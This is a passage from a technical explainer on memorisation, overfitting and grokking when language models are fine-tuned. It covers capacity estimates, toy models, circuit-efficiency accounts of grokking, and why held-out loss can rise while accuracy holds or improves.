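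Borkar and colleagues measured how much one gradient step on a passage lowered its loss, returning to the pretrained weights before each test. On code, mathematics, web text and books, 39 to 78% of the passages that the models later memorised were in the quarter with the largest drop given their starting loss. In five of the six datasets, passages with a large drop shared more phrases with Pythia's pretraining data than those with a small drop. Models therefore fit familiar material faster, even when the particular passage is new.

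### Model size

The standard evidence that larger models memorise faster comes from pretraining. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the tokens, even when all models used the same learning rate. They also memorised a larger share of the text before their held-out perplexity began to rise. Tirumala and colleagues leave the cause open. It may be that more weights contribute to the squared length of the gradient, so a single update can lower an example's loss further.

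Borkar and colleagues found the same trend when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights for one epoch. The share of passages memorised grew as the number of weights to the power 0.39 on conversations, 0.43 on code and 0.83 on web text, so a model ten times larger would memorise 2.5 to 7 times as many passages. The exponents for conversations and code are imprecise because they are based on only five model sizes. The largest model also memorised 93 to 95% of the passages that the smallest did, which suggests that the larger models memorised the same easy passages and many harder ones.

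The effect of model size on memorisation also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation grew markedly with model size under full fine-tuning and LoRA but hardly at all under prompt-based methods, which train an addition to the input and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

Faster memorisation does not always make a larger model worse on unseen examples. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the larger models started with lower test perplexity, but it then rose faster. In the Baseten study, however, the rise was steeper in a 1.7B model than in 8B models.

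Learning rate and stopping point may explain some of the disagreement. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on texts containing private details. Size had no consistent effect on memorisation when they stopped each run at its lowest validation loss. On student essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes shared a learning rate, but the least when they lowered its learning rate. With longer training on a set of clinical cases, larger models memorised more than smaller ones. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models memorised new material faster in continued pretraining but were slower to extend it to related categories.

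### Learning rate

In Whitaker's small-scale runs on Llama-2-7B, the learning rate affected how soon the validation loss got worse. At the higher of two rates, it got clearly worse almost as soon as the data began to repeat, while at the lower rate it worsened little until the third epoch.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied this more systematically, using student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases. They split each dataset in half, fine-tuned one model on each half and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the same private detail. They counted a detail as memorised if it was much more probable under the model that trained on it. By this and other measures, memorisation rose with the learning rate on all three kinds of data, even though every run stopped at its lowest validation loss.

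A higher learning rate also speeds up training, so the runs that used one might just have been further along. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked this on the essays and the clinical cases by comparing runs at equal training loss. The higher rate still produced more memorisation, although the margin was smaller when they measured it against the model trained on the other half. They suggest that a larger step stores more of each example per exposure, but they could not explain why. The gradient formula does not explain it either, because a higher η increases the effect on every example in proportion, including the effects that generalise.

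In the same experiments, models also memorised more of each example when the training set was smaller. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that each example then accounts for a larger share of the updates, and that there is less shared structure to learn.

### Storage capacity

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by using data that it can only memorise. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so a sequence carries 704 bits and gives no help in predicting any other. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch for a million updates and calculated how many bits the model had stored about each sequence *x*:

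$$m(x) = 704 + \log_2 p(x)$$

A model that has learned nothing about a sequence gives it a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and scores 0, and a model that predicts it with certainty scores 704. As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total score rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. These are lower bounds, since a better-trained model might store more. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and measured only 0.78 bits per weight for another family of small models.

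The capacity can be compared with the content of a typical fine-tuning set. Suppose it has 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, and the pretrained model starts with a loss of 1. Loss in natural logarithms converts to bits when divided by ln 2, which is 0.693, so the answers contain

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 300 \times 1}{0.693} \approx 432{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

that the model cannot yet predict. This is roughly the most it would have to store, because some of it is shared between answers and needs to be learned only once. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 on a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights. At 3.6 bits each it could hold 144 million bits, and the dataset would fill 0.3% of it.

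A figure from whole models may not apply to adapters, but Tan, Du and Feng (2026) have since measured adapters directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. On a very small base model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 and were still improving when training stopped. At 2 bits per weight, the adapter in the example holds 80 million bits. The dataset fills 0.5% of that, and it would take about 185,000 such answers to fill the adapter. The lowest nonzero LoRA result on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.53 bits per weight, from an adapter on the attention layers alone. Even at that rate, the dataset would fill only about 2% of the adapter. The largest model tested had only 1.5 billion weights, so the example extrapolates somewhat.

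Pretraining does not add to this capacity. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a randomly initialised model with a trainable output scale stored random tokens slightly better than adapters on a pretrained model. Pretraining therefore seems to help a model memorise familiar kinds of text quickly without increasing how much it can store.

Tan and colleagues also measured how quickly an adapter memorises data. They planted random eight-digit numbers in a fine-tuning set and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on it for three epochs. When a number appeared once in the set, and so three times in training, the adapter stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits. This makes the correct number about 20 times as probable as it would be in a random guess. When a number appeared four times in the set, and so 12 times in training, the adapter stored 18.9 bits of each number.

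Spare capacity makes memorisation possible, but it does not show that a model will memorise before it generalises. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter for three epochs on 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%, while the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples, although it had room for more than 4 million at 2 bits per weight. By contrast, when Morris and colleagues trained models from scratch on text, held-out loss began to fall only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. If fine-tuning worked the same way, a nearly empty adapter could not have improved on new additions. It did improve because the pretrained model could already solve most of them and needed only a small adjustment that worked for every example. Whether a model memorises or generalises first therefore depends on how quickly each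 lowers the training loss, which capacity alone does not determine.

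## Why does memorisation finish before generalisation when examples are few?

When a training set is small, each example gets a large share of the training, so a model can fit it through changes that don't help with other examples. The training loss falls close to zero, and learning almost stops, before the model has learned much of what the examples have in common. When examples are added, the model memorises each one more slowly, but it doesn't learn their shared rule more slowly. Small networks trained from scratch sometimes learn the rule long after they have memorised the data, which is known as grokking. There is little evidence that fine-tuned language models do this.

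### A toy model of rule and memory

A toy model shows why the number of examples matters. It is this text's own illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a model's score for the right answer to training example *i* is

$$z_i = a\,s + b\,p_i$$

All examples share the parameter *s*, which stands for the rule. Each example also has its own parameter *p*ᵢ, which stands for the model's memory of it. The constants *a* and *b* set how strongly the parameters affect the score, and all parameters start at zero. A score of *z* gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 4 gives 98%.

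Gradient descent on the average loss of *N* examples changes each parameter in proportion to the error signal *r*, which is one minus the probability of the right answer. Every example pushes *s* in the same direction, so the average push on *s* is *ar*. Only one example in *N* pushes a given *p*ᵢ, so its average push is *br*/*N*. If *R* is the sum of the error signal over all updates, multiplied by the learning rate, then

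$$s = aR, \qquad p_i = \frac{bR}{N}$$

and the scores are

$$z_{\text{train}} = \left(a^2 + \frac{b^2}{N}\right)R, \qquad z_{\text{held-out}} = a^2 R$$

The held-out score is lower because the model has no memory of an unseen example. As a share of the training score, it is

$$\frac{z_{\text{held-out}}}{z_{\text{train}}} = \frac{N}{N + b^2/a^2}$$

With only one example, memory raises the score *b*²/*a*² times as fast as the rule does. This ratio is large when the gradients of different examples have little in common. The table uses a ratio of 1,000, counts a set as fitted at a training score of 4, and scales the update counts so that the largest set needs 1,000 updates.

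| Training examples | Held-out score as a share of training score | Updates to fit the set | Held-out probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 550 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1,000 | 97% |

The model fits the smallest set in a tenth as many updates as the largest, but by then it has learned much less of the rule. More training hardly helps because the error signal shrinks exponentially as the training score rises, and at a score of 4 it has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. With 100 examples, a held-out probability of 88% would require a training score of 22, which takes about 60 million times as many updates as a score of 4.

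For sets much smaller than *b*²/*a*², the number of updates needed to fit the data is roughly proportional to *N*, so the number of passes is roughly constant. The Baseten runs also overfitted after a roughly constant number of passes. The comparison is loose, because the toy model describes when the training set is fitted, not when held-out loss starts to rise. For the comparison to hold, *b*²/*a*² would also have to be well above 15,000, the size of the largest Baseten set.

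Experiments on diffusion models trained from scratch give more direct evidence for the effect of dataset size. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that memorisation began after a training time that grew linearly with the number of examples, while the training time needed to produce good samples stayed constant. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same linear growth for a model trained on Wikipedia text. The model's validation loss rose when it started copying training passages. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), a model trained on a moderate amount of data from an artificial grammar learned only the lowest-level rules before it began to memorise, but with more data it learned the whole grammar before memorising.

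The toy model simplifies training in three important ways. First, its memories of training examples have no effect on unseen ones, so its held-out score never falls. In a real network, different examples share the same weights, so memorising one can spoil the prediction for another. Second, the toy model has the rule available from the start, whereas a real network may have to learn the features that express it. Third, the balance between rule and memory is fixed, so the toy model cannot memorise first and switch to the rule later.

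### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Some networks memorise their training examples first and generalise later. Power and colleagues first described this pattern, called grokking, in 2021, in small networks trained on arithmetic. A standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. It can reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs while still doing badly on the test pairs, then get almost all of the test pairs right after much more training.

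*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two kinds of circuit, which are mechanisms inside the model that turn an input into scores for the possible answers. A memorising circuit stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit computes the sum. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The memorising circuit needs a larger norm for every example it stores, while the generalising circuit's norm stays the same because it already handles new examples. Above some number of examples, the generalising circuit is therefore more efficient.

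The toy model has the same crossover. If every training example must reach a score of *Z*, the sum of the squared parameters is *NZ*²/*b*² with memory alone and *Z*²/*a*² with the rule alone. These are equal when *N* = *b*²/*a*², which is 1,000 in the example above. At that dataset size, the held-out score is also half the training score.

According to Varma and colleagues, grokking takes three ingredients:

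- the network can fit the training data with either a memorising or a generalising circuit
- the generalising circuit is more efficient
- the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly

In a simulation of this, training could adjust the strengths of two ready-made circuits. With all three ingredients, test loss fell long after training loss. With a less efficient generalising circuit, test loss stayed high. When the network learned both circuits equally fast, test loss fell immediately.

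"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured the weight norm that networks trained on modular addition needed to reach a given score. This norm rose with the number of examples in networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, but not in networks that had learned the addition rule.

The theory also led Varma and colleagues to predict two effects that nobody had reported before. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising. The team trained networks on all the pairs until they got every answer right, then continued training on only a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. In "semi-grokking", the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture of both. This clearly happened in at least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples. In one, accuracy on unseen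 pairs rose late in training but stopped at 83%.

### The role of weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every update. After a network has memorised its training set, higher scores still reduce the loss, but only slightly, and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. The efficient circuit produces higher scores with the same amount of weight, so it gradually replaces the memorising one. Varma and colleagues predicted that the strength of weight decay would affect how long this takes but not the crossover size, since it does not change which circuit is more efficient. In their ungrokking experiments, accuracy fell at almost the same subset size at every strength they tried, as predicted.

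In the toy model, weight decay would not cause a switch. It shrinks *s* and every *p*ᵢ by the same percentage, and the updates always add to them in the same proportion, so the balance between them stays fixed. For grokking to occur, the rule must start late as well as be efficient.

Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks grokked modular addition and subtraction without it, and their weight norm kept rising. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete for such cases, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though more slowly than weight decay does.

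Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show another way a network can learn the general rule late. In their model, every input has one faint core feature that reveals the right label and many nuisance features that are pure noise. The network can fit the training labels quickly by exploiting chance patterns in the noise, but the weight on the core feature, which is a product of two parameters, grows slowly because the feature is faint.

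If there are more nuisance features than examples, the network can fit every label using those features alone. The error signal then disappears, weight decay erodes whatever the network had learned about the core feature, and accuracy on new inputs ends at chance. If there are more examples than nuisance features, the nuisance features cannot fit every label exactly. The remaining error keeps the network learning the core feature, so it can eventually generalise, even without weight decay. Too much weight decay prevents this by keeping the weight on the core feature small. In a simulation with 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and a very faint core feature, a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to stop the network from generalising.

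The length of the delay between memorisation and generalisation depends on the training settings. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that this delayed generalisation, called grokking, occurs even in linear regression with weight decay, and that suitable settings can lengthen the delay or remove it.

### Critical data size

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for the crossover in language tasks as well as arithmetic. They define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a model reaches a chosen test accuracy after fitting its training set. With far fewer examples than this, the model only memorises. Near the critical size, it memorises first and generalises later, and well above it, it does both together.

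On modular addition, a one-layer network memorised its training set within 500 updates for every set size tested. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, its accuracy on unseen pairs never reached 50%. With about 2,000, it reached 100% after roughly 3,500 updates, and with larger sets that took about 500 updates.

Zhu and colleagues then trained one-layer networks to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset. To slow generalisation, they multiplied the initial weights by ten and used little weight decay. Test accuracy stayed near 50% for about 350,000 updates and then jumped to about 87%. Test accuracy rose more gradually with dataset size than it had in arithmetic, from about 67% on small fractions of the data to about 80% on larger ones. On Yelp business reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%. On IMDB, larger networks needed more data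 to generalise.

The critical size is a sharp threshold in arithmetic but a much less sharp one in language, where it depends on the accuracy required. Even in arithmetic, it depends on the set-up. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports no grokking on modular addition after 40,000 epochs with 20% of the pairs, or about 2,550, although Zhu and colleagues' network needed only about 2,000. With 30 to 50% of the pairs the network grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised immediately. The critical size also depends on how long the network is trained, because the time to grok rises extremely fast as the training set shrinks.

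### Memorisation time and generalisation time

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measure how long memorisation and generalisation each take. They use these times to explain why a larger network needs more data, which a critical size does not explain. Their task was modular division with a prime modulus *q*. They trained on half of all possible pairs, so a larger prime gives a larger training set.

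Generalisation time is the number of epochs until a network gets 99% of unseen pairs right. Memorisation time is the number of epochs until a network of the same size fits 99% of an equally large set with random answers. Song and Ye trained networks of many sizes on ten primes from 97 to 139 and found three outcomes, depending on network size. The smallest networks learned neither the training pairs nor the rule. Medium-sized networks generalised without delay, because they learned the rule before they could have memorised the data. Large networks memorised first and generalised later.

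The medium-sized networks included some with more than enough capacity to store the whole training set. What mattered was which process finished first. For a network with *M* weights, the two times roughly followed

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,q^{-0.45}M^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{15.5f}$$

Here *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the random answers would fill, *A* is about 802 million and *B* is 2.94. As the network grows, both memorisation and generalisation get faster, but memorisation time falls more steeply at first. More data raises *f*, which slows memorisation, while generalisation takes slightly fewer epochs. The fitted laws give these approximate values.

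| Weights | Training examples | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 6,328 | 2,800 | 210 |
| 500,000 | 6,328 | 16 | 45 |
| 500,000 | 9,591 | 44 | 41 |

The small network learns the rule long before it could memorise the training set. The network with four times as many weights memorises the set first, but with about 50% more data, memorising the set and learning the rule take it nearly the same time. Zhu and colleagues' larger networks probably needed more data for the same reason.

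The point where the two measured times cross predicted well which primes would need larger networks to grok, but consistent grokking started in networks about a third smaller than it predicted. The laws also imply that no network of any size should grok consistently for primes above about 168, or 14,000 training examples. Song and Ye found five exceptions at primes from 173 to 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

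These laws come from one family of two-layer networks trained with dropout and strong weight decay, and the constants change with the training settings. The two processes also overlap. A network learning division may be memorising at the same time, so the measured generalisation time does not measure rule learning alone.

### Does this carry over to pretrained models?

Memorisation and generalisation should also compete during fine-tuning, because this only requires that some weight changes improve predictions on one example and others improve predictions on many. The long delay before generalisation probably won't carry over, because a pretrained model already has many of the features that these small networks must first learn.

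*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) tested the effect of ready-made features in small networks. A larger network received its input embeddings, the vectors that represent the inputs, from a weaker model trained until it did somewhat better than chance. The larger network then generalised without a delay on several tasks. Pretraining supplies far more than embeddings, so it should shorten the delay at least as much when the features suit the task.

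Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect no sudden jump. In modular addition, the available circuits either memorise quickly but need large weights or generalise slowly but need smaller ones, with nothing in between. A language model uses many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these vary widely in how quickly they are learned and how large their weights must be. They would improve at different times, so the overall improvement would tend to be gradual.

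Ungrokking is the most similar of their experiments to fine-tuning, because in both cases a network that already generalises continues training on a small set. But ungrokking takes prolonged training with weight decay, and the small set comes from the same task as before, whereas fine-tuning usually introduces new material. Ungrokking still shows that training on a small set can replace a rule the network has already learned.

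### Accuracy before memorisation

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, studied the order in which fine-tuned language models memorise and generalise. They trained Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on worked solutions from GSM8K and from MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Because a solution can be correct without matching the reference wording, it is possible to tell when a model can solve a training problem before it has memorised the reference solution.

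After each epoch, Kang and colleagues let the model write several solutions to every training problem and recorded the share with the right final answer. They also calculated the perplexity of the reference solution. Once it fell below a threshold τ, they treated the problem as memorised and gave it no credit for accuracy from that epoch. The accuracy before memorisation of problem *i* at epoch *m* is

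$$\min\left\{\max_{m' \le m}\ \text{Acc}_i(m')\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{Perp}_i(m') > \tau\right],\ \text{Acc}_i(m)\right\}$$

The indicator function, written as a bold 1, equals one while the perplexity is above τ and zero otherwise. If a model solves a problem in 80% of attempts before memorising it and in 100% afterwards, the problem counts as 80%.

Averaged over the training set, this number was close to the accuracy on unseen problems. It explained 94% of the variation in test accuracy for Llama on GSM8K and 95% on MATH, and 97% and 88% for Gemma. Ordinary training accuracy was a poor guide, because several models solved nearly all their training problems but differed widely on new ones. The comparison included learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 1,000, and runs on a half and a quarter of the data with the number of updates held fixed.

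Kang and colleagues chose the threshold τ that made the prediction most accurate, which requires some test results. They found that a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked on other runs with the same model and dataset. A new model or dataset needs a new threshold, so the prediction cannot fully replace a test set.

Another experiment suggests that the measure picks out problems the model has merely memorised. Kang and colleagues made the model begin its solutions with "First" or "We know that", which often differed from the wording it had learned. Accuracy on the training problems had been nearly perfect but fell, most sharply on those with low accuracy before memorisation. When they collected more examples similar to these problems, they needed about half to two thirds as much data as with random selection to reach the same test accuracy.

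These results are consistent with the toy model, in which learning weakens as memorisation accounts for more of the fit to the training data. They are also evidence against grokking. If the models had often found a better method after memorising the solutions, test accuracy would have risen well above its level before memorisation. It did not, although the longest runs lasted only 12 epochs.

### Delayed generalisation in pretrained models

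The closest case to grokking in a pretrained language model comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. The model's accuracy on the 500 test problems in MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%.

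Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540. With a different training problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Eventually the model's answers to the training problem became multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and mostly as accurate as before.

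Wang and colleagues argue that this is not grokking. The model scored 71.8% on MATH500 with the basic training objective alone and 71.4% with weight decay. A term that rewards varied output did help late in training, and without it the scores hardly improved after about step 150. This makes sense because the model writes 1,024 new solutions to its one problem at every step, so it keeps training on different text. In supervised fine-tuning, it would see the same reference solution each time. The test scores also never had the long, flat period at a low level that is typical of grokking.

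Song and Ye explain grokking by which process finishes first, and models differ in a similar way in reinforcement learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on eight to 2,048 problems and recorded when the reward on the training problems levelled off. With eight mathematics problems, the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B levelled off after 302 steps. The model had gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH500 by then and gained at most 1.5 afterwards. The reward for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct levelled off after 55 steps, when the model had gained only 10.8 points. Llama often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorisation.

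Pretraining seems to account for much of this difference. Pretraining the Llama base model further on mathematics and then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning made it learn more slowly from the rewards and generalise better. In these runs, most of the improvement came while the model was still fitting its training problems, whereas in grokking it comes afterwards.

There are fewer cases of generalisation following memorisation in supervised fine-tuning. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models first memorised facts by rote, then learned to answer differently worded questions about them after a second round of training with meaningful prompts. They improved more when they had memorised the facts more thoroughly. Memorising first did no harm, but the improvement came from new training data, not from extra passes over the old data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*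 (2026) reports scores that dipped and then recovered over eight epochs of fine-tuning on long worked solutions, but those models temporarily lost an ability they already had.

Other reports of grokking in language models come from pretraining or from small models trained from scratch. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. Its performance on some groups of test questions improved well after the loss on related training text had levelled off. The timing differed between groups, and Li and colleagues conclude that a single jump across most of the data "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found delays for five kinds of grammatical knowledge, also in pretraining. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports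 a late jump on questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia, in a small model trained from scratch for up to 300,000 updates.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning is not grokking

A fine-tuned model typically improves on unseen examples early in training, and any later gains in accuracy, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, come mostly while it is still fitting the training answers. In grokking, performance on unseen examples stays poor until long after the model has fitted its training data, and then rises sharply. Some of these results look like grokking because the model keeps improving after it has fitted its training data.

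Zhu and colleagues suggest that grokking may happen too quickly to notice in large language models, because large datasets and regularisation speed up generalisation. They made it visible by training on less data and starting with much larger weights. Their suggestion is hard to test because a delay too short to measure looks the same as no delay. Even if they are right, their suggestion gives no reason to expect that a fine-tuned model that has already overfitted will improve later.

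A better test would be to fine-tune a pretrained model on a few thousand examples for hundreds of passes, with and without weight decay, and see whether held-out loss falls again after its initial rise. The fine-tuning studies described here stopped far too early to rule out a later fall. Until someone observes one, there is little reason to continue a fine-tuning run in the hope that the model will grok.

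## Why can held-out loss get worse while accuracy holds or improves?

Held-out loss depends on the probability a model gives to a reference answer, while accuracy depends only on whether the model's final answer is right. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the loss without lowering accuracy. It can make the model more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, and it can shift the model towards a particular way of wording answers, which makes the reference wording improbable. A model can also maintain its accuracy on one test while getting worse elsewhere, such as on less familiar problems.

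### Growing confidence

Suppose a model answers questions with two options. It gets 80% of them right and always gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7. When it is right, the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. When it is wrong, the correct option has a probability of only 0.3, and the loss is 1.204. The average is

$$0.80 \times 0.357 + 0.20 \times 1.204 = 0.53$$

Now suppose further training multiplies all the log-odds by four. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the ratio rises from 2.33 to 2.33⁴, or about 29.6, and the preferred option's probability rises to 0.967. If accuracy improves to 82% at the same time, the loss becomes

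$$0.82 \times 0.033 + 0.18 \times 3.422 = 0.64$$

The model is more accurate than before, but its loss is about a fifth higher. Correct answers now add almost nothing to the loss, while the loss on each wrong answer has risen from 1.20 to 3.42. Greater confidence can reduce the loss on a correct answer by at most another 0.03, but the loss on a wrong answer has no upper limit. Accuracy depends only on which option ranks first, so scaling up the log-odds doesn't change it.

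At 82% accuracy, the best constant probability for the preferred option would be 0.82, which gives a loss of 0.47. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy in this way is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far models depart from this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence:

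$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B*ₘ is the set of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total number of predictions. In the example, the error rises from 0.10 to about 0.15, and the model changes from underconfident to overconfident.

Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the test loss rose while the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27%. They argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. It then becomes more confident on unseen images too, including those it gets wrong.

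As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, a model that minimised this loss on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence arises when the model can fit a limited training set almost completely, because it then makes too few mistakes on the training examples to limit its confidence.

This effect also appears in classification tasks, where differences in wording can't explain it because each example has one correct label. In *StutterStigma-TR*, Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026) fine-tuned a Turkish BERT model on 4,333 social-media posts about stuttering to tell stigmatising posts from neutral and supportive ones. Held-out loss was lowest at epoch 4, but F1, a classification score that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was highest at epoch 15.

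Dölek and Sadeghzadeh also compared two regularisation settings, which limit how closely a model fits its training data. Between its minimum and epoch 20, held-out loss rose by 2.06 under the original setting but by only 0.30 under the one they chose instead. The best F1 scores were almost identical, at 75.9% and 75.8%, so most of the rise in loss was largely unrelated to how well the model could classify.

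*Switchcraft* (2026) reports the same pattern in 20 runs of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Held-out loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5, while F1 improved slightly and levelled off at about 0.91 over epochs 7 to 12.

The evidence on calibration in larger fine-tuned models is mixed. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on instructions can seriously harm calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for each reference token, reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), calibration was worse at the end of fine-tuning than after the first epoch in 110 of 216 comparisons, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

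Fine-tuning does not always make a model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a calibration error of only 0.034 for Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning. The effect probably depends on the number of passes over the data, the training answers and how researchers measure confidence.

### Settling on one wording

With longer answers, held-out loss can also rise because the model comes to favour one of several equally good wordings. Suppose an answer can begin in four equally good ways, and the reference answers use each of them a quarter of the time. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39 at that point. If further training raises one opening to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the average loss rises to 3.46. Accuracy stays the same because the model still always writes a good opening.

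Ruan and colleagues trace this narrowing to the training rule. A model computes a score *z*ⱼ for every token *j* and converts the scores into probabilities *p*ⱼ. If the reference token is *y*, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

The bold 1 equals one for the reference token and zero for all others. An update therefore raises the reference token's score and lowers each other token's score in proportion to its own probability, even if some of those tokens would lead to equally good answers. In a large and varied dataset, different examples favour different wordings, so their effects partly balance out. When training repeats a small dataset, each prompt is paired with the same answer wording every time.

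This helps to explain why some early instruction-following models kept improving long after their held-out loss was at its lowest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, which began by fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on answers written by contractors. Held-out loss began to rise after one epoch, but further training improved both people's ratings and the scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI therefore used the reward model's score to choose among the fine-tuned models.

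In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 selected prompts and answers for 15 epochs. During training, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, but so did the helpfulness of the answers it generated, which ChatGPT graded on a six-point scale. The pattern was similar for models with 7 and 30 billion weights and for other mixtures of training data. Because perplexity did not indicate answer quality, Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints by hand from between epochs 5 and 10, using 50 development prompts.

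Here the narrowing may even have helped. Zhou and colleagues chose training answers in a consistent assistant-like style but measured perplexity on answers by many different Stack Exchange users. A model that adopts the assistant style more firmly will assign lower probability to those users' wording, while a grader may find its answers more helpful.

*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) reports a similar result for Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 4,000 examples. Held-out loss was lowest at epoch 2, but a grader preferred the model's answers most often at epoch 11, after an adjustment for length. The checkpoints were compared on only 100 held-out prompts, so the exact best epoch is uncertain, but the gap between 2 and 11 is large.

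### Telling the two causes apart

Temperature scaling is the standard test for excess confidence. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out examples. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so a classifier's accuracy stays the same. In the two-option example, a temperature of about 2.2 would lower the later model's loss from 0.64 to 0.47. The earlier model could reach only 0.50 with its best temperature, so the later model would correctly rank as better. For the type of image classifier that Guo and colleagues followed during training, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 12.7% to 1.0%.

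With long answers, this test cannot fully separate the two causes, because temperature scaling also spreads probability back over alternative wordings. It would therefore lower the loss in the example with four openings too. A better test is to measure the loss separately on held-out problems the model solves and those it gets wrong. If the only change is that the model is more confident in its final answers, the loss should fall on the solved problems and rise on the others. If the model now favours a wording that differs from the reference solution, the loss on that solution should rise on the solved problems too.

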